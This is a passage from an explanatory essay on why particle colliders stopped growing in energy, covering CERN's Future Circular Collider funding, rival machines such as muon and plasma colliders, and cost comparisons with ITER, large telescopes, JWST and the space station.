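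The May 2026 vote on the Strategy was unanimous, so Germany did not vote against it, but a country can support a scientific ranking without promising to pay for the project at the top. Fountas writes that some member states, which he does not name, asked for an analysis of the options to help them get the project through national approval. CERN's management agreed to study the options only on paper, and the Council declined to develop any alternative alongside the main design. In October, *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), on the German site WinFuture, still described Germany as holding back, while Thomson was visiting European capitals to win support.

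If the money falls short, the Strategy's second choice is a reduced version of the same machine, with two collision points instead of four, 40 per cent less power in its accelerating cavities and no top-quark programme. These changes would save only about 15 per cent, or 2.3 billion francs, leaving well over half of the funding gap. The power determines how many particles can circulate, so the reduced machine would record well under half as many collisions in the same running time.

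The savings are small because slightly more than a third of the cost is for excavating the tunnel, which has to be the same length for a modest machine as for an ambitious one. Womersley thought in 2024 that savings of 10 to 20 per cent, together with general economies, could fit the project within CERN's existing budget, but that now looks optimistic.

### Public consultation

France and Switzerland have also had to consult the people who live above the tunnel. CERN (2026) prepared a dossier for these consultations, which came before any decision to commit money. The French debate ran from 2 June to 1 October 2026 (Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin, 2026, *Projet FCC du CERN : retour sur quatre mois de débat public*). More than 2,400 people took part, according to Lyon Capitale's *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*, and 80 local politicians from both countries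 signed an open letter asking for more time and openness. Their concerns were more about the environmental effects of construction than about the science. The commission running the debate set 3 December as the date for its conclusions, and CERN has to reply to them.

Campaigners in Geneva have started collecting signatures for a constitutional initiative that would put major CERN projects to an advisory public vote. Swissinfo's *Geneva campaigners demand local say on Future Circular Collider* reports that they need 5,696 signatures and expect to submit them in February 2027, which leaves little time for a vote before the Council's decision in May 2028. The opponents also expect the cost to double, but Swissinfo's report includes no calculation to support this. The LHC's overrun of about a third in 2001 would be a more cautious guide, and even that would add 5 billion francs, nearly as much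 as the present gap.

### The rival machines

Several other proposed machines could be used to study the Higgs boson or reach higher energies. Their cost estimates date from different years and follow different accounting rules, so the table below gives only a rough comparison.

| Machine | Collision energy | Estimated cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, first stage | Up to 365 GeV | 15.3 billion francs | Decision due in 2028 |
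| CEPC, China | 240 GeV | 36.4 billion yuan (about $5 billion) | Absent from the 2026–30 plan |
| International Linear Collider, Japan | 250 GeV | 735–803 billion yen (about $7 billion in 2018) | No commitment from Japan to host it |
| Linear collider at CERN | 250 GeV | 9.3 billion francs | Possible if even the reduced FCC proves too expensive |
| Stronger proton magnets in the LHC's tunnel | 27 TeV | 7.2 billion francs (2018) | Not recommended |
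| Muon collider | 10 TeV | $12–18 billion | Research stage |

China's Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) would be a ring 100 kilometres round, very similar to the first stage of the FCC. Its designers' 2023 cost estimate is about a quarter of CERN's estimate for its own machine. Chinese laboratories have built X-ray sources for about a third of the usual price, so part of the difference may be real. The Chinese government left the collider out of its plan for 2026 to 2030. Yifang Wang, who leads the project, told Physics Today that his community would seek government support for joining CERN's machine, and would propose its own again if CERN's did not have approval by 2029.

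This weakens one argument for the FCC, that Europe could lose its lead to China. CERN's brochure quotes that warning from Mario Draghi's report to the European Commission on competitiveness. Thomson said in September that the Chinese plans were not very concrete. He also doubted that a Chinese machine of this size would deliver results, saying it was almost a miracle that the LHC worked at all.

Japan has been undecided for years about hosting the International Linear Collider. In 2017 the collider's designers cut its energy from 500 to 250 GeV to save money, which shortened it to about 20 kilometres. In 2019 the Japanese government said it was not ready to declare an intention to host the machine, and in 2022 an expert panel advised it that moving to a preparatory laboratory was premature. Other governments have been reluctant to pledge money before Japan decides.

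A linear collider at CERN is the most obvious cheaper option. Electrons that travel in a straight line lose almost nothing to synchrotron radiation, so engineers can build a tunnel just long enough for the first energy and extend it later. It would have lower luminosity than the ring, and only one detector could take data at a time. In *Future Collider Update*, a post on his physics blog, Woit found it odd that the Strategy's fallback was a version of the same ring costing 15 per cent less, when a linear collider would cost about half as much. At 9.3 billion francs, the linear collider would cost about 60 per cent as much as the ring.

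The difference in price is 6 billion francs, the same amount that Thomson says is missing. On these estimates, CERN could build the linear collider from its regular budget with little outside help. European physicists compared the two and preferred the ring, which needs new money. Jakobs calls the alternatives inferior. The ring would offer more physics, and its tunnel would make the later proton collider possible.

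Reusing the LHC's tunnel would save even more money, as it did in the 1990s. An electron–positron collider there could just reach the energy needed to make Higgs bosons, but at a collision energy of 240 GeV each particle would radiate about 6 GeV per lap, compared with less than 2 GeV in the larger ring. With the same electric power, it could therefore keep less than a third as many particles circulating. A proton collider with 16 tesla magnets could reach about 27 TeV in the same tunnel, twice the LHC's energy, but it would need these difficult magnets from the start and would leave no way to reach higher energies later.

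### Muon colliders

A muon is a particle like an electron but 207 times heavier, so at the same energy in the same ring it radiates about 2 billion times less. It also has no known parts, so the factor of six between electron and proton colliders applies to muons too, and a 10 TeV muon collider would explore about the same range as a 60 TeV proton collider. Magnets of 16 tesla would bend a 5 TeV muon beam on a radius of about a kilometre, and the whole collider ring could be about 10 kilometres around.

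A muon collider is hard to build because muons decay. At rest they last about 2.2 millionths of a second on average. Relativity stretches this to about a tenth of a second at 5 TeV, enough for some 3,000 laps of a 10-kilometre ring. Physicists make muons by firing protons at a target, and the muons emerge with a wide range of directions and energies. A collider would have to pack them into a narrow beam and accelerate them to full energy before most of them decay.

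The proposed method, ionisation cooling, passes the beam through a light material that takes energy from its motion in every direction, then uses accelerating cavities to restore only the forward motion. In 2020 a British experiment called MICE showed that the first step works, sending muons through the material one at a time without re-accelerating them. A collider would need both steps, repeated over hundreds of metres with intense bunches of muons.

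Roser and colleagues' task force estimated that a 10 TeV muon collider would cost $12 billion to $18 billion, roughly a third of its estimate for a 100 TeV proton machine. The muon collider design includes several parts that nobody has built. Womersley calls it riskier than the FCC but thinks Fermilab would be a natural place for it. Woit points out that the next step, developing the technology, would cost far less than a 100-kilometre tunnel.

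### Plasma acceleration

All of these machines accelerate particles in metal cavities, which limits the strength of the accelerating field. Above roughly 100 million volts per metre, the field tears electrons out of the cavity walls and causes sparks that damage them. In 1979 Toshiki Tajima and John Dawson proposed accelerating particles in a plasma instead. A plasma is a gas whose atoms have already separated into electrons and ions, so a strong field can't break it down.

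A short laser pulse or a dense bunch of particles enters the plasma and pushes its light electrons aside. The heavier ions barely move. Their positive charge pulls the electrons back, the electrons overshoot, and a wave forms that follows the pulse at nearly the speed of light. A second bunch of electrons placed just behind the pulse rides in the wave's electric field. The strongest field that a simple wave can support is about

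field in volts per metre ≈ 96 × √(plasma electrons per cubic centimetre)

A plasma with 10¹⁷ electrons per cubic centimetre, far thinner than air, can thus support about 30 billion volts per metre.

Experiments have reached such fields. In 2007 a team at Stanford sent 42 GeV electrons through 85 centimetres of plasma, and a few at the tail of the bunch doubled their energy in a field of about 50 billion volts per metre. The added energy came from the electrons in front. Stanford's conventional accelerator had needed about three kilometres to bring the electrons to 42 GeV. In 2024 a group at Berkeley used a laser to produce electron bunches of about 9 GeV in 30 centimetres of plasma, or about 30 billion volts per metre. At that rate 1 TeV would take about 33 metres, compared with about 10 kilometres of copper cavities.

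A plasma collider would need dozens of accelerating sections, because a laser pulse or driving bunch runs out of energy within a metre or so. Each section needs a fresh driver, and magnets between sections have to refocus the electron beam. In 2016 the Berkeley group joined two sections, but the second captured only a few per cent of the electrons. The magnets also take up space, which lowers the average gradient. In one design, the gradient is 6.4 billion volts per metre inside the plasma but only about 1.2 billion averaged over the length of the accelerator.

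Positrons are even harder to accelerate in a plasma than electrons, because the cavity that forms behind the driver is full of positive ions, which draw electrons towards the axis and push positrons out. Researchers at Stanford have accelerated positrons by several GeV in about a metre, but nobody has yet done it with the narrow, uniform and efficient beam that a collider requires.

The machine would also have to deliver enough beam power. The International Linear Collider would collide more than 6,000 bunches every second, while Berkeley's laser fires about once a second. Lasers of this type turn well under 1 per cent of their electricity into light. Panofsky's argument that the beam power of a linear collider grows as the square of its energy still applies to plasma machines, and the laser's inefficiency further increases the electricity they need.

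In 2023, Brian Foster, Richard D'Arcy and Carl Lindstrøm proposed avoiding the positron problem by accelerating electrons to 500 GeV in plasma and positrons to only 31 GeV in ordinary cavities. The collision energy is 2√(E₁E₂), or about 250 GeV, which is enough to produce Higgs bosons. The products fly off in the electrons' direction, so the detector has to be lopsided. The first design was 3.3 kilometres long, and they estimated its cost at about a quarter of the International Linear Collider's. A 2025 revision was longer and more expensive.

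At higher energies the saving is less clear. Roser and colleagues estimated that a 15 TeV laser-driven plasma collider would cost $18 billion to $80 billion, or $1,200 to $5,300 per MeV of collision energy. The range is wide because little is known about what such lasers would cost. On the same basis, a 100 TeV proton collider would cost $300 to $500 per MeV, or $1,800 to $3,000 once the energy is divided among the proton's quarks, and a 10 TeV muon collider would cost $1,200 to $1,800. Plasma has raised the accelerating gradient to several hundred times that of metal cavities, but on these estimates it has not yet reliably lowered the cost per unit of energy.

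## Did cost or physics end the growth in energy?

Physicists explain the slowdown in three ways. Some say governments refused to pay for machines that engineers could have built. Others say the high cost itself results from a physical limit, because magnetic fields and synchrotron radiation determine how large a machine has to be and how much power it needs. A third group thinks demand has weakened because no theory now guarantees a discovery at a particular energy. The answer may differ from one energy to the next, so it is best to start with the 40 TeV machine that Congress cancelled in 1993.

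### Could anyone have built the 40 TeV machine?

Whether cost or physics ended the growth in energy depends mainly on the magnets. A superconducting magnet quenches when part of its coil warms up and stops superconducting, and operators then have to shut it down at once. New magnets often quench several times at rising currents before they reach full field, a process called training. A collider needs magnets that train quickly and then run with some margin below the quench limit.

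In 1989 the Super Collider's dipoles did not have that margin. Physics Today reported in 1990 that a panel led by Gus Voss of DESY in Hamburg and Thomas Kirk of Fermilab doubted that the magnets could reach 20 TeV per beam and noted that nobody planned to test a string of identical magnets. The Super Collider laboratory's decision to widen the bore also improved the margin, because it left room for more superconductor and so reduced the current in each strand. In *Concerns About Developing and Producing Magnets for the Superconducting Super Collider* (1991), GAO saw a significant risk that the magnets would not work as intended, because the Department of Energy had not yet tested a full-size dipole of the new design.

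Most of those doubts were gone by the end of 1992. Fermilab had tested nine full-length dipoles of the new design, seven of them assembled by General Dynamics staff. Those seven reached their operating current without significant training, according to *Test of Fermilab built, post-ASST, 50-mm-aperture, full length SSC dipole magnets*. Grinstein (1992) wrote in *The SSC* that a typical magnet quenched at most once below its operating current of 6,500 amperes, and after that only above 7,000. He was a theorist on the laboratory's staff and got these figures from colleagues. Fermilab cooled one dipole to 1.8 kelvin and reached 9.5 tesla. The Super Collider needed 6.6 tesla, and the LHC runs at 8.3.

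On 14 August 1992 engineers in Texas ran five dipoles and a quadrupole together at 6,520 amperes, six weeks ahead of schedule. Early in 1994, after the cancellation, the Department of Energy paid for a last test of ten dipoles and two quadrupoles. In *Power Tests of a String of Magnets Comprising a Full Cell* (1995), Burgett, Cromer and colleagues called the dipoles "more than adequate" for 20 TeV beams, although they did not find the string's upper limit.

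The same tests showed that the connecting sections between groups of magnets, which house valves and power leads, let in too much heat. Burgett and colleagues considered the problem potentially fatal to the collider, though they expected a redesign to solve it. In the SSC Laboratory's retrospective, *Superconducting Super Collider* (1994), staff described other open problems. The magnets of the largest booster had to change field about 15 times as fast as those of the main ring, and at that speed several test magnets quenched below their operating current. Nobody had settled whether the main ring's beam pipe needed a special liner to protect its vacuum. The laboratory's director and the government's advisers nevertheless saw no technical obstacle to finishing the machine, and the published tests broadly support that view.

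Mass production was less certain. Burgett and colleagues mention about 20 full-length dipoles with the wider bore, and the collider needed about 8,300. The decision to start full production was not due until April 1994, and GAO expected the two magnet development contracts to overrun by 25 and 37 per cent. The LHC later provided some evidence that mass production was possible, when European manufacturers delivered its 1,232 main dipoles, which use the same alloy at a higher field. Engineers could probably have built the 40 TeV machine, but nobody knew exactly what it would cost or how long it would take.

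Russia gave up a collider at about the same time. *Ultimate Colliders* lists a 6 TeV proton machine at Protvino, which would have reached three times the Tevatron's energy, among the projects that ended after construction began.

### Can anyone make the magnets for 100 TeV?

A 100 TeV proton collider in CERN's proposed 91-kilometre tunnel would need dipoles of about 16 tesla. Niobium–titanium cannot produce that field, and Fermilab's 9.5 tesla was already close to its limit in a dipole, so the designers depend on niobium–tin, whose performance has improved slowly. A Fermilab dipole coil reached 11.4 tesla in a test structure in 2006, according to *Status of Nb3Sn accelerator magnet R&D at Fermilab* (2011). A Fermilab test dipole later reached 14.5 tesla, but it was only about a metre long and its performance soon fell, especially after engineers warmed it up and cooled it down again, according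 to *MDPCT1 quench data and performance analysis* (2022). A collider's magnets have to survive many such cycles.

The only niobium–tin magnets in series production for a collider are the focusing magnets for the LHC's upgrade, which needs a few dozen. *Challenges and Lessons Learned from fabrication, testing and analysis of eight MQXFA* (2023) describes tests of the first eight magnets of one type. One magnet quenched when its power supply shut off at 16,530 amperes, and the current it could carry then fell to about 15,700 amperes. Another needed a repair to a joint in its conductor, after which its quench current changed with temperature in the opposite direction from what was expected. Engineers can test and repair eight magnets individually, but such problems would be much harder to handle across the thousands of dipoles in a 100 TeV ring, which would also run at a considerably higher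 field.

Engineers therefore cannot yet make these magnets in quantity. In 2015, Shiltsev likewise rated the energy of the proposed 100 TeV machine "not yet" feasible. He thought it might take two decades to develop 16 tesla magnets at an acceptable price, a third to a fifth of the LHC's price per TeV.

A 100 TeV collider does not require stronger magnets, however, because a longer ring needs a weaker field. With the LHC's magnets and layout, it would be about 190 kilometres around. Shiltsev's 2014 formula puts the cost of a ring of that length drawing 400 MW at about $33 billion, compared with $30 billion for a 100-kilometre ring with 16 tesla magnets. The formula uses the same coefficient for all superconducting magnets, so it may understate the cost of the stronger ones and overstate the extra cost of the longer ring. It also leaves out the difficulty of finding a site. By this estimate,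 either ring would cost about three times what Shiltsev thinks the world can afford.

Some proposals would reach much higher energies with weaker magnets. One, for a collider in the Gulf of Mexico, would use 3.2 tesla magnets in a ring 1,900 kilometres around to reach 500 TeV. *Ultimate Colliders* estimates that this collider would cost more than $80 billion and use more than a gigawatt of power.

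### Is cost only physics in another form?

Woit argued in a discussion on his blog that circular colliders had reached the end of their technology in the tunnel that LEP and the LHC shared. Synchrotron radiation limited the energy of electrons, and the difficulty of making stronger dipole magnets limited that of protons. On this view, the loss of people who know how to build such rings may be unavoidable, because the rings have reached the end of their usefulness. He exempted linear and muon colliders, which do not have these limits.

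He is largely right about electrons. Electron rings are limited to collision energies of about 1 TeV. At that energy, according to *Ultimate Colliders*, a particle would radiate all its energy in one lap of a ring with a bending radius of 10 kilometres. A linear collider avoids the problem, but no government has agreed to build a new one.

For protons the same limit is about 25,000 TeV, nearly 2,000 times the LHC's energy. Other effects become a problem at much lower energies. Above 100 to 200 TeV, the heat from synchrotron radiation forces designers to limit the number of protons, which lowers the luminosity. The protons are also more likely to hit one another, since their total cross-section roughly triples between 1 TeV and 1,000 TeV. At high luminosity the beams would last an hour or even minutes, and the collider would spend much of its time refilling. The detectors would have to untangle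 a thousand or more collisions each time two bunches crossed.

These effects make very high energies less useful but set no sharp limit, and physicists have changed their minds about where the practical limit lies. In 2015 Shiltsev expected no proton rings above 100 TeV because of the radiation. In 2023 he included in his survey a 14,000 TeV ring around the Moon, which would need roughly a third of the world's present electricity production.

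Physics determines how many metres of magnet a proton ring needs at a given field, but the price of each metre also depends on manufacturing, wages and the size of the order. The argument that physics sets the cost is therefore strongest as an explanation of why the price per TeV stopped falling quickly. Panofsky had feared this would happen, and the Super Collider's estimates confirmed it.

### The promise of a discovery

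The LHC's supporters could make a promise that supporters of the next machine cannot. It came from a flaw in the Standard Model as it would be without a Higgs boson or something that does the same job. When two W bosons collide, the calculated strength of their scattering is roughly

a ≈ E² / (16π v²)

Here E is the collision energy of the two W bosons, and v is 246 GeV, a constant that physicists know from radioactive decay. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so a cannot exceed one half. The formula gives a larger value when E is above √(8π) × v, or about 1.2 TeV. Some new particle or force therefore had to appear at or below about that energy. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Hank Thacker used a similar argument to show that the Higgs boson, if it existed, should weigh no more than about 1 TeV.

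A collider that could search everything up to that energy would find either the Higgs boson or whatever took its place. By 1992 Grinstein could put theoretical upper limits of 600 to 800 GeV on the Higgs mass, and he expected LEP either to find the particle or to rule out masses below about 80 GeV. For masses between 80 GeV and those limits, he described how the Super Collider's detectors could find it, in most cases within a year of running at full luminosity. The difficulty was that collisions would produce background pairs of particle jets at least 100,000 times as often as Higgs bosons.

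The same promise made the Super Collider more expensive. In late 1989, when the redesign looked likely to add about $1 billion, the SSC Laboratory asked a group of physicists whether to lower the beam energy, which affected the cost more than any other performance figure. The group advised keeping 20 TeV per beam because a weaker machine would be more likely to miss what it was built to find, and a government advisory panel agreed in January 1990. CERN accepted a lower energy for the LHC, which still found the Higgs boson in 2012. The boson's mass, 125 GeV, was within reach of either machine.

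The discovery of the Higgs boson removed the argument for the next step up in energy. With a Higgs boson of 125 GeV in the calculation, the terms that grow with energy cancel, and the probabilities stay below one at any energy an accelerator could reach. The Standard Model then need not fail below about 10¹⁶ TeV, where gravity becomes important. In the early 1980s, Panofsky heard a well-known theorist say that 2 TeV was too low by a factor of 10¹³ for anything really interesting to happen.

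Physicists still have reasons to expect new particles. Canelli points out that the Standard Model cannot explain dark matter or why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Physicists cannot work out from either fact what energy they need. Grinstein listed particles besides the Higgs boson that the Super Collider might find, including the partners that a theory called supersymmetry predicts for the known particles. The LHC has found none of these other particles.

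### Critics and defenders of a larger machine

Many theorists had expected such particles to have masses near the Higgs boson's because of an argument called naturalness. Quantum effects from very heavy particles should push the Higgs boson's mass far above 125 GeV unless several large contributions cancel almost exactly, and new particles within the LHC's reach would have explained the cancellation. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in *Lost in Math* (2018) that naturalness is a matter of taste that theorists mistook for evidence. She concluded in a New York Times article in January 2019 that physicists had no good reason to expect a larger collider to find new particles, and that spending the money elsewhere would do more for science.

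Woit agrees that the proposed rings in Europe and China are not guaranteed to find anything new. Chen Ning Yang, a Nobel laureate, opposed the Chinese collider too, though Woit does not know how much Yang's opposition affected the government.

David Nataf, a reader of Woit's blog, replied that he was surprised to see any scientist object to exploring an unknown frontier because it did not guarantee a discovery. Another reader, Peter Shor, answered that it matters whether the chance of seeing something new is 50 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Nataf thought nobody exploring the unknown could know which it was.

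History supports Nataf to some extent. Panofsky said in a 1983 talk that physicists had rarely built accelerators for the "right" reason, and that the most important results had usually come in areas the designers did not have in mind. He also admitted that it was already hard to name the energy the next machine should reach, except for finding a few particles such as the W, the Z and the top quark. Stanford's linear accelerator revealed point-like parts in the proton that its planners had not expected. But those surprises came from much cheaper machines, and several later machines, including the LHC, have found little that theorists had not predicted.

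Defenders also warn that a long gap would scatter the people and companies that can build colliders. That is a reason to build some machine soon, but not necessarily a larger ring.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because much of their dispute is about price. Woit wrote that there would be a very strong argument for CERN's new ring if it cost $1 billion to $5 billion and the laboratory could pay from its own budget. Panofsky, who wanted higher energies, had set a similar condition in 1983. The price that physicists can easily defend has therefore fallen now that a discovery is no longer guaranteed.

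### How budgets compare with the machines

The US Department of Energy spent a little over $600 million on particle physics in fiscal year 1993, not counting the Super Collider, and about $1.2 billion in 2024. American consumer prices slightly more than doubled in that time, so spending fell somewhat in real terms. CERN's budget rose from 924 million francs to about 1.4 billion over three decades. Swiss prices rose by a little over a fifth, so the budget grew by between a fifth and a quarter in real terms. Shiltsev's estimates of world spending, $3 billion in 2015 and $4 billion in 2023, grew at about the rate of inflation.

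The cost of the leading machine has grown far more. Panofsky put the cost of Fermilab's original 500 GeV ring, which opened in the 1970s, at $250 million in the dollars of the day, or $400 million in 1983 dollars. That is about $580 million in 1993 dollars.

| Machine | Cost | Annual budget for comparison | Years of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermilab's original ring | $0.58 billion (1993 dollars) | US, 1993: $0.6 billion | 1 |
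| Superconducting Super Collider | $11 billion | US, 1993: $0.6 billion | 18 |
| LHC, as estimated in 1993 | 2.23 billion francs | CERN, 1993: 0.92 billion francs | 2.4 |
| Future Circular Collider, first stage | 15.3 billion francs | CERN, 2024: 1.4 billion francs | 11 |

By European accounting, the Super Collider would have cost perhaps seven to nine years of the American particle physics budget, still about three times the LHC's cost relative to CERN's annual budget.

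If collision energy had kept growing tenfold per decade, each flagship machine would have cost about three times as much as the one built a decade earlier under Shiltsev's square-root law, or ten times as much under Panofsky's linear law. Budgets that barely outpace inflation could not support either rate of cost growth for long without new technology or older machines to reuse.

### Which observations separate the explanations?

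Governments rejected designs that engineers could have built while cheaper machines went ahead, as we would expect if unwillingness to pay ended the growth. Congress cancelled the Super Collider, which had working magnets, when its estimated cost was $11 billion. The LHC went a third over budget but survived because CERN could absorb the overrun.

If physics limited energy by making higher energies too expensive, energy should start to grow again when a new technology makes each TeV much cheaper, even if budgets stay flat. No technology has done this yet. Niobium–tin magnets have raised the field without lowering the price per TeV, and plasma acceleration has not reliably lowered it either. A 16 tesla dipole at a third of the LHC's price per TeV would be a good test. If governments still refused to fund the machine at that price, the limit would need another explanation.

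Weak demand does not explain the original slowdown, because growth stopped between 1983 and 1993, when the promise of a discovery was strongest. Weak demand may better explain the present difficulty. China left even its much cheaper collider out of its current five-year plan.

Cost was therefore the limit at 40 TeV, where the physics was ready. At 100 TeV the strong magnets are not ready, but a longer ring could use existing ones at about the same price, so cost is again the more direct obstacle. Physics makes these machines expensive, and the lack of a promised discovery makes it harder to persuade anyone to pay for them.

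CERN's decision in 2028 will do little to settle whether cost or physics ended the growth in energy, because the proposed first stage would reach only 365 GeV, below the current record. The upgraded LHC could provide a clearer test between 2030 and 2041. If it found strong indirect evidence of a particle just beyond its reach, physicists would again have a definite energy to aim for. If governments still turned down a larger proton collider, they would be objecting to the price.

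## Do other kinds of large scientific machine face a cost ceiling?

If governments will pay only so much for a single machine, the limit should appear outside particle physics too. Giant telescopes, the fusion reactor ITER, the James Webb Space Telescope and the International Space Station all depend at least partly on public money, as colliders do. The figures below use different price bases, so they show each project's scale better than the exact growth in its cost.

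| Project | Early estimate | Latest cost | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European 100-metre telescope | About €1.2 billion (2005) | Never built | Replaced by a 39-metre telescope costing about €1.5 billion |
| Thirty Meter Telescope | $0.6 billion (2000 dollars) | $2.7 billion (2024 report, price base not given) | In final design |
| ITER | €5.9 billion (2008 prices) | At least $20 billion (adjusted for inflation) | Under construction |
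| James Webb Space Telescope | $1–2 billion (early 2000s) | $9.7 billion (as spent) | In use |
| International Space Station | $8 billion (1984 dollars) | About $75 billion for the United States alone by 2013 (as spent) | In use |

### The price of a wider mirror

Astronomers want wide mirrors because the light a telescope collects grows with the square of the mirror's diameter, and a wider mirror can also show finer detail. The cost grows even faster. *The Scaling Relationship Between Telescope Cost and Aperture Size* (van Belle, Meinel and Meinel, 2021) compared the costs of about 30 telescopes and found that cost rose as the 2.8 power of diameter before 1980 and the 2.5 power afterwards. Doubling the diameter of a modern telescope therefore multiplies its cost by five or six but the light it collects by only four.

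A telescope's cost rises so steeply because much of the telescope grows in all three dimensions as the mirror gets wider. The dome has to enclose the whole instrument, so its volume grows roughly as the cube of the mirror's diameter. The steel that holds the mirror in shape as it tilts grows almost as fast.

Better technology lowered telescope costs after 1980. Computers allowed more compact mounts, and mirrors with shorter focal lengths needed shorter tubes and smaller domes. Later, builders made mirrors from many small segments, as in the 10-metre Keck telescopes in Hawaii. Van Belle and colleagues estimate that each generation of technology cuts the cost at a given diameter by a factor of two or three without changing how steeply cost rises with size. Panofsky described accelerators in much the same way.

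With the segmented mirrors of the early 2000s, a 30-metre telescope was expected to cost $1.4 billion and a 100-metre one about $26 billion, in 2000 dollars. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since the largest telescopes in the data were 10 to 12 metres across.

The European Southern Observatory (ESO) nevertheless hoped to build a 100-metre telescope for about €1.2 billion by mass-producing identical parts. In 2005 reviewers advised it to build something smaller and less risky. ESO moved to a 42-metre design and in 2011 cut that to 39 metres to save money. The 39-metre mirror has 15 per cent of the area of the 100-metre one, but about 15 times the area of a Keck mirror. Under the 2.5-power law, the 39-metre telescope should cost about a tenth as much as the 100-metre one.

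That would still be about $2.6 billion in 2000 dollars. ESO approved the telescope in 2012 at €1.08 billion, or roughly $1 billion in 2000 dollars. Van Belle and colleagues expected one new generation of technology to make about that much difference, though ESO may have counted different items.

### Two American telescopes and one budget

American astronomers planned two large telescopes, the 25.4-metre Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope, proposed for Hawaii. In 2024 the local news site This Is Tucson reported their costs as about $2.54 billion and $2.7 billion. If the Thirty Meter Telescope's figure is in 2024 dollars, it equals about $1.5 billion in 2000 dollars. That is close to the $1.4 billion that van Belle and colleagues expected, but two and a half times the early estimate.

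In February 2024 the National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation (NSF), recommended that the agency spend no more than $1.6 billion on the two telescopes and asked it to explain how it would choose between them. A footnote reprinted by the Hawaii Free Press states the amount in "real year dollars as of 2020", which leaves unclear how much future inflation it covers.

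The annual cost was also a problem. According to AIP, astronomers had assumed that NSF spending on the telescopes would peak at about $350 million a year. NSF's entire budget for building large facilities was $234 million in fiscal year 2024.

Physics Today's *NSF likely to drop one of its two planned giant telescopes* reported that Congress encouraged NSF to keep both telescopes. However, Congress did not provide the money to build them. NSF moved the Giant Magellan into final design in June 2025, according to GMTO Corporation's *Giant Magellan Telescope Names Daniel T. Jaffe as President* (2026). Its partners have invested more than $1 billion, so the capped federal money would roughly cover the rest. The partners hope to begin full construction in fiscal year 2028, according to Space.com's *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*.

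The Thirty Meter Telescope entered final design on 2 December 2026, but its backers are not currently asking NSF for money, according to EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase*. Both American telescopes therefore remain possible, and NSF has not yet had to choose which one to build.

### ITER and the cost of sharing

ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its magnets will hold a hot hydrogen plasma inside a doughnut-shaped chamber while atomic nuclei fuse. ITER is designed to produce 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of heating, but will not generate electricity. The European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the cost.

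The partners had already cut the design to save money. In 1998 they had plans for a 1,500 MW reactor, but the United States withdrew and the others asked for one at about half the cost. For the smaller version, they gave up the goal of a plasma that could burn without outside heating but kept the tenfold gain in power. The United States rejoined in 2003.

The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) gives the 2001 construction estimate for the smaller reactor as €5.9 billion in 2008 prices. In 2010 the members adopted a much more expensive plan. A fusion news bulletin, *ITER Council Approves New Project Baseline; Names New Director* (2010), put its cost at about €15 billion, while Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* gives roughly €13 billion, extrapolated from the European share.

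ITER has no exact total cost because its members supply more than 80 per cent of the project's value as finished parts, and each pays for its own. In 2018 the US Department of Energy put the cost at $65 billion, while ITER's managers kept to their estimate of $22 billion, according to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE's cost estimate of fusion project* (2018). The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) starts with $10 billion and adds $5.2 billion each for the 2016 and 2024 plans, for a total of $20.4 billion.

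Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, a Romanian report based on an article in The Economist, gives a higher figure of $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars. This may be an extrapolation from American spending, since the United States pays for one-eleventh of construction and had contributed just over $2.9 billion by 2023, and eleven times that is about $32 billion. This method assumes that every member pays American prices for its parts, which is unlikely.

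Sharing the work among so many members also raised the cost. Six members make parts of the magnets, for example, because each wanted to build important components. The European Commission found that the central ITER Organization kept changing the design while the members' own agencies paid the resulting costs. By the end of 2015, Europe's agency had overruns of more than €2 billion. Members then used part of their cash contributions to the central organization to create a reserve fund for its design changes. They also cut the number of deputy directors-general from seven, one per member, to two.

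ITER's construction was due to finish in 2016. ITER now plans to start research in 2034 and to use the deuterium–tritium fuel needed for full fusion power in 2039. In its *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the ITER Organization blamed the delay on the pandemic, faulty parts and optimistic planning. Assembly has gone better since then. Workers had installed six of the nine core modules by July 2026, nearly half a year early, according to 24 Kanal's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*.

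ITER's treaty makes the project hard to cancel because Europe, as host, cannot withdraw, and every member must deliver its parts whatever they cost. European contracts have also gone to companies in at least 20 countries. The cost to any one partner outside Europe is fairly small. The United States provided $240 million in fiscal year 2024, about 30 per cent of its fusion science budget, and American law protects it from overruns on other members' parts. By 2026 the share had fallen to about 21 per cent of an $806 million budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026).

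### The telescope Congress nearly cancelled

In the early 2000s, van Belle and colleagues put the cost of the James Webb Space Telescope at $1 billion to $2 billion, about the same as Hubble's. NASA had already reduced the planned mirror from 8 metres to about 6.5, which kept two-thirds of its area. The mirror and a sunshield the size of a tennis court still had to fold to fit inside a rocket. Astronauts could not repair the telescope 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, so engineers had to test everything thoroughly before launch.

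In 2009 NASA formally estimated that the James Webb Space Telescope would cost $4.96 billion and launch in 2014. A year later an independent panel put the minimum cost at $6.5 billion and blamed poor budgeting and management rather than the technology. In July 2011 the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have ended the project.

The full House never voted separately on whether to cancel the telescope, though it had done so for the Superconducting Super Collider. Barbara Mikulski of Maryland, where NASA manages the telescope, led the Senate's spending panel for the agency, and the panel kept the project going. That November Congress provided about $530 million for the year and capped development costs at $8 billion.

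In 2018 NASA raised the total to $9.66 billion, including $8.8 billion for development, and Congress raised the cap to match. These figures exclude European and Canadian contributions, which included the rocket and some of the instruments. The telescope launched in December 2021.

### The space station

In 1984 President Reagan proposed a permanently crewed space station that NASA expected to build for $8 billion. By 1993 NASA had spent about $11 billion on it and put nothing into orbit. President Clinton ordered a cheaper design, and NASA planned to finish it for another $17.4 billion, spending no more than $2.1 billion a year. In June 1993 the House voted to continue the project by a margin of one vote.

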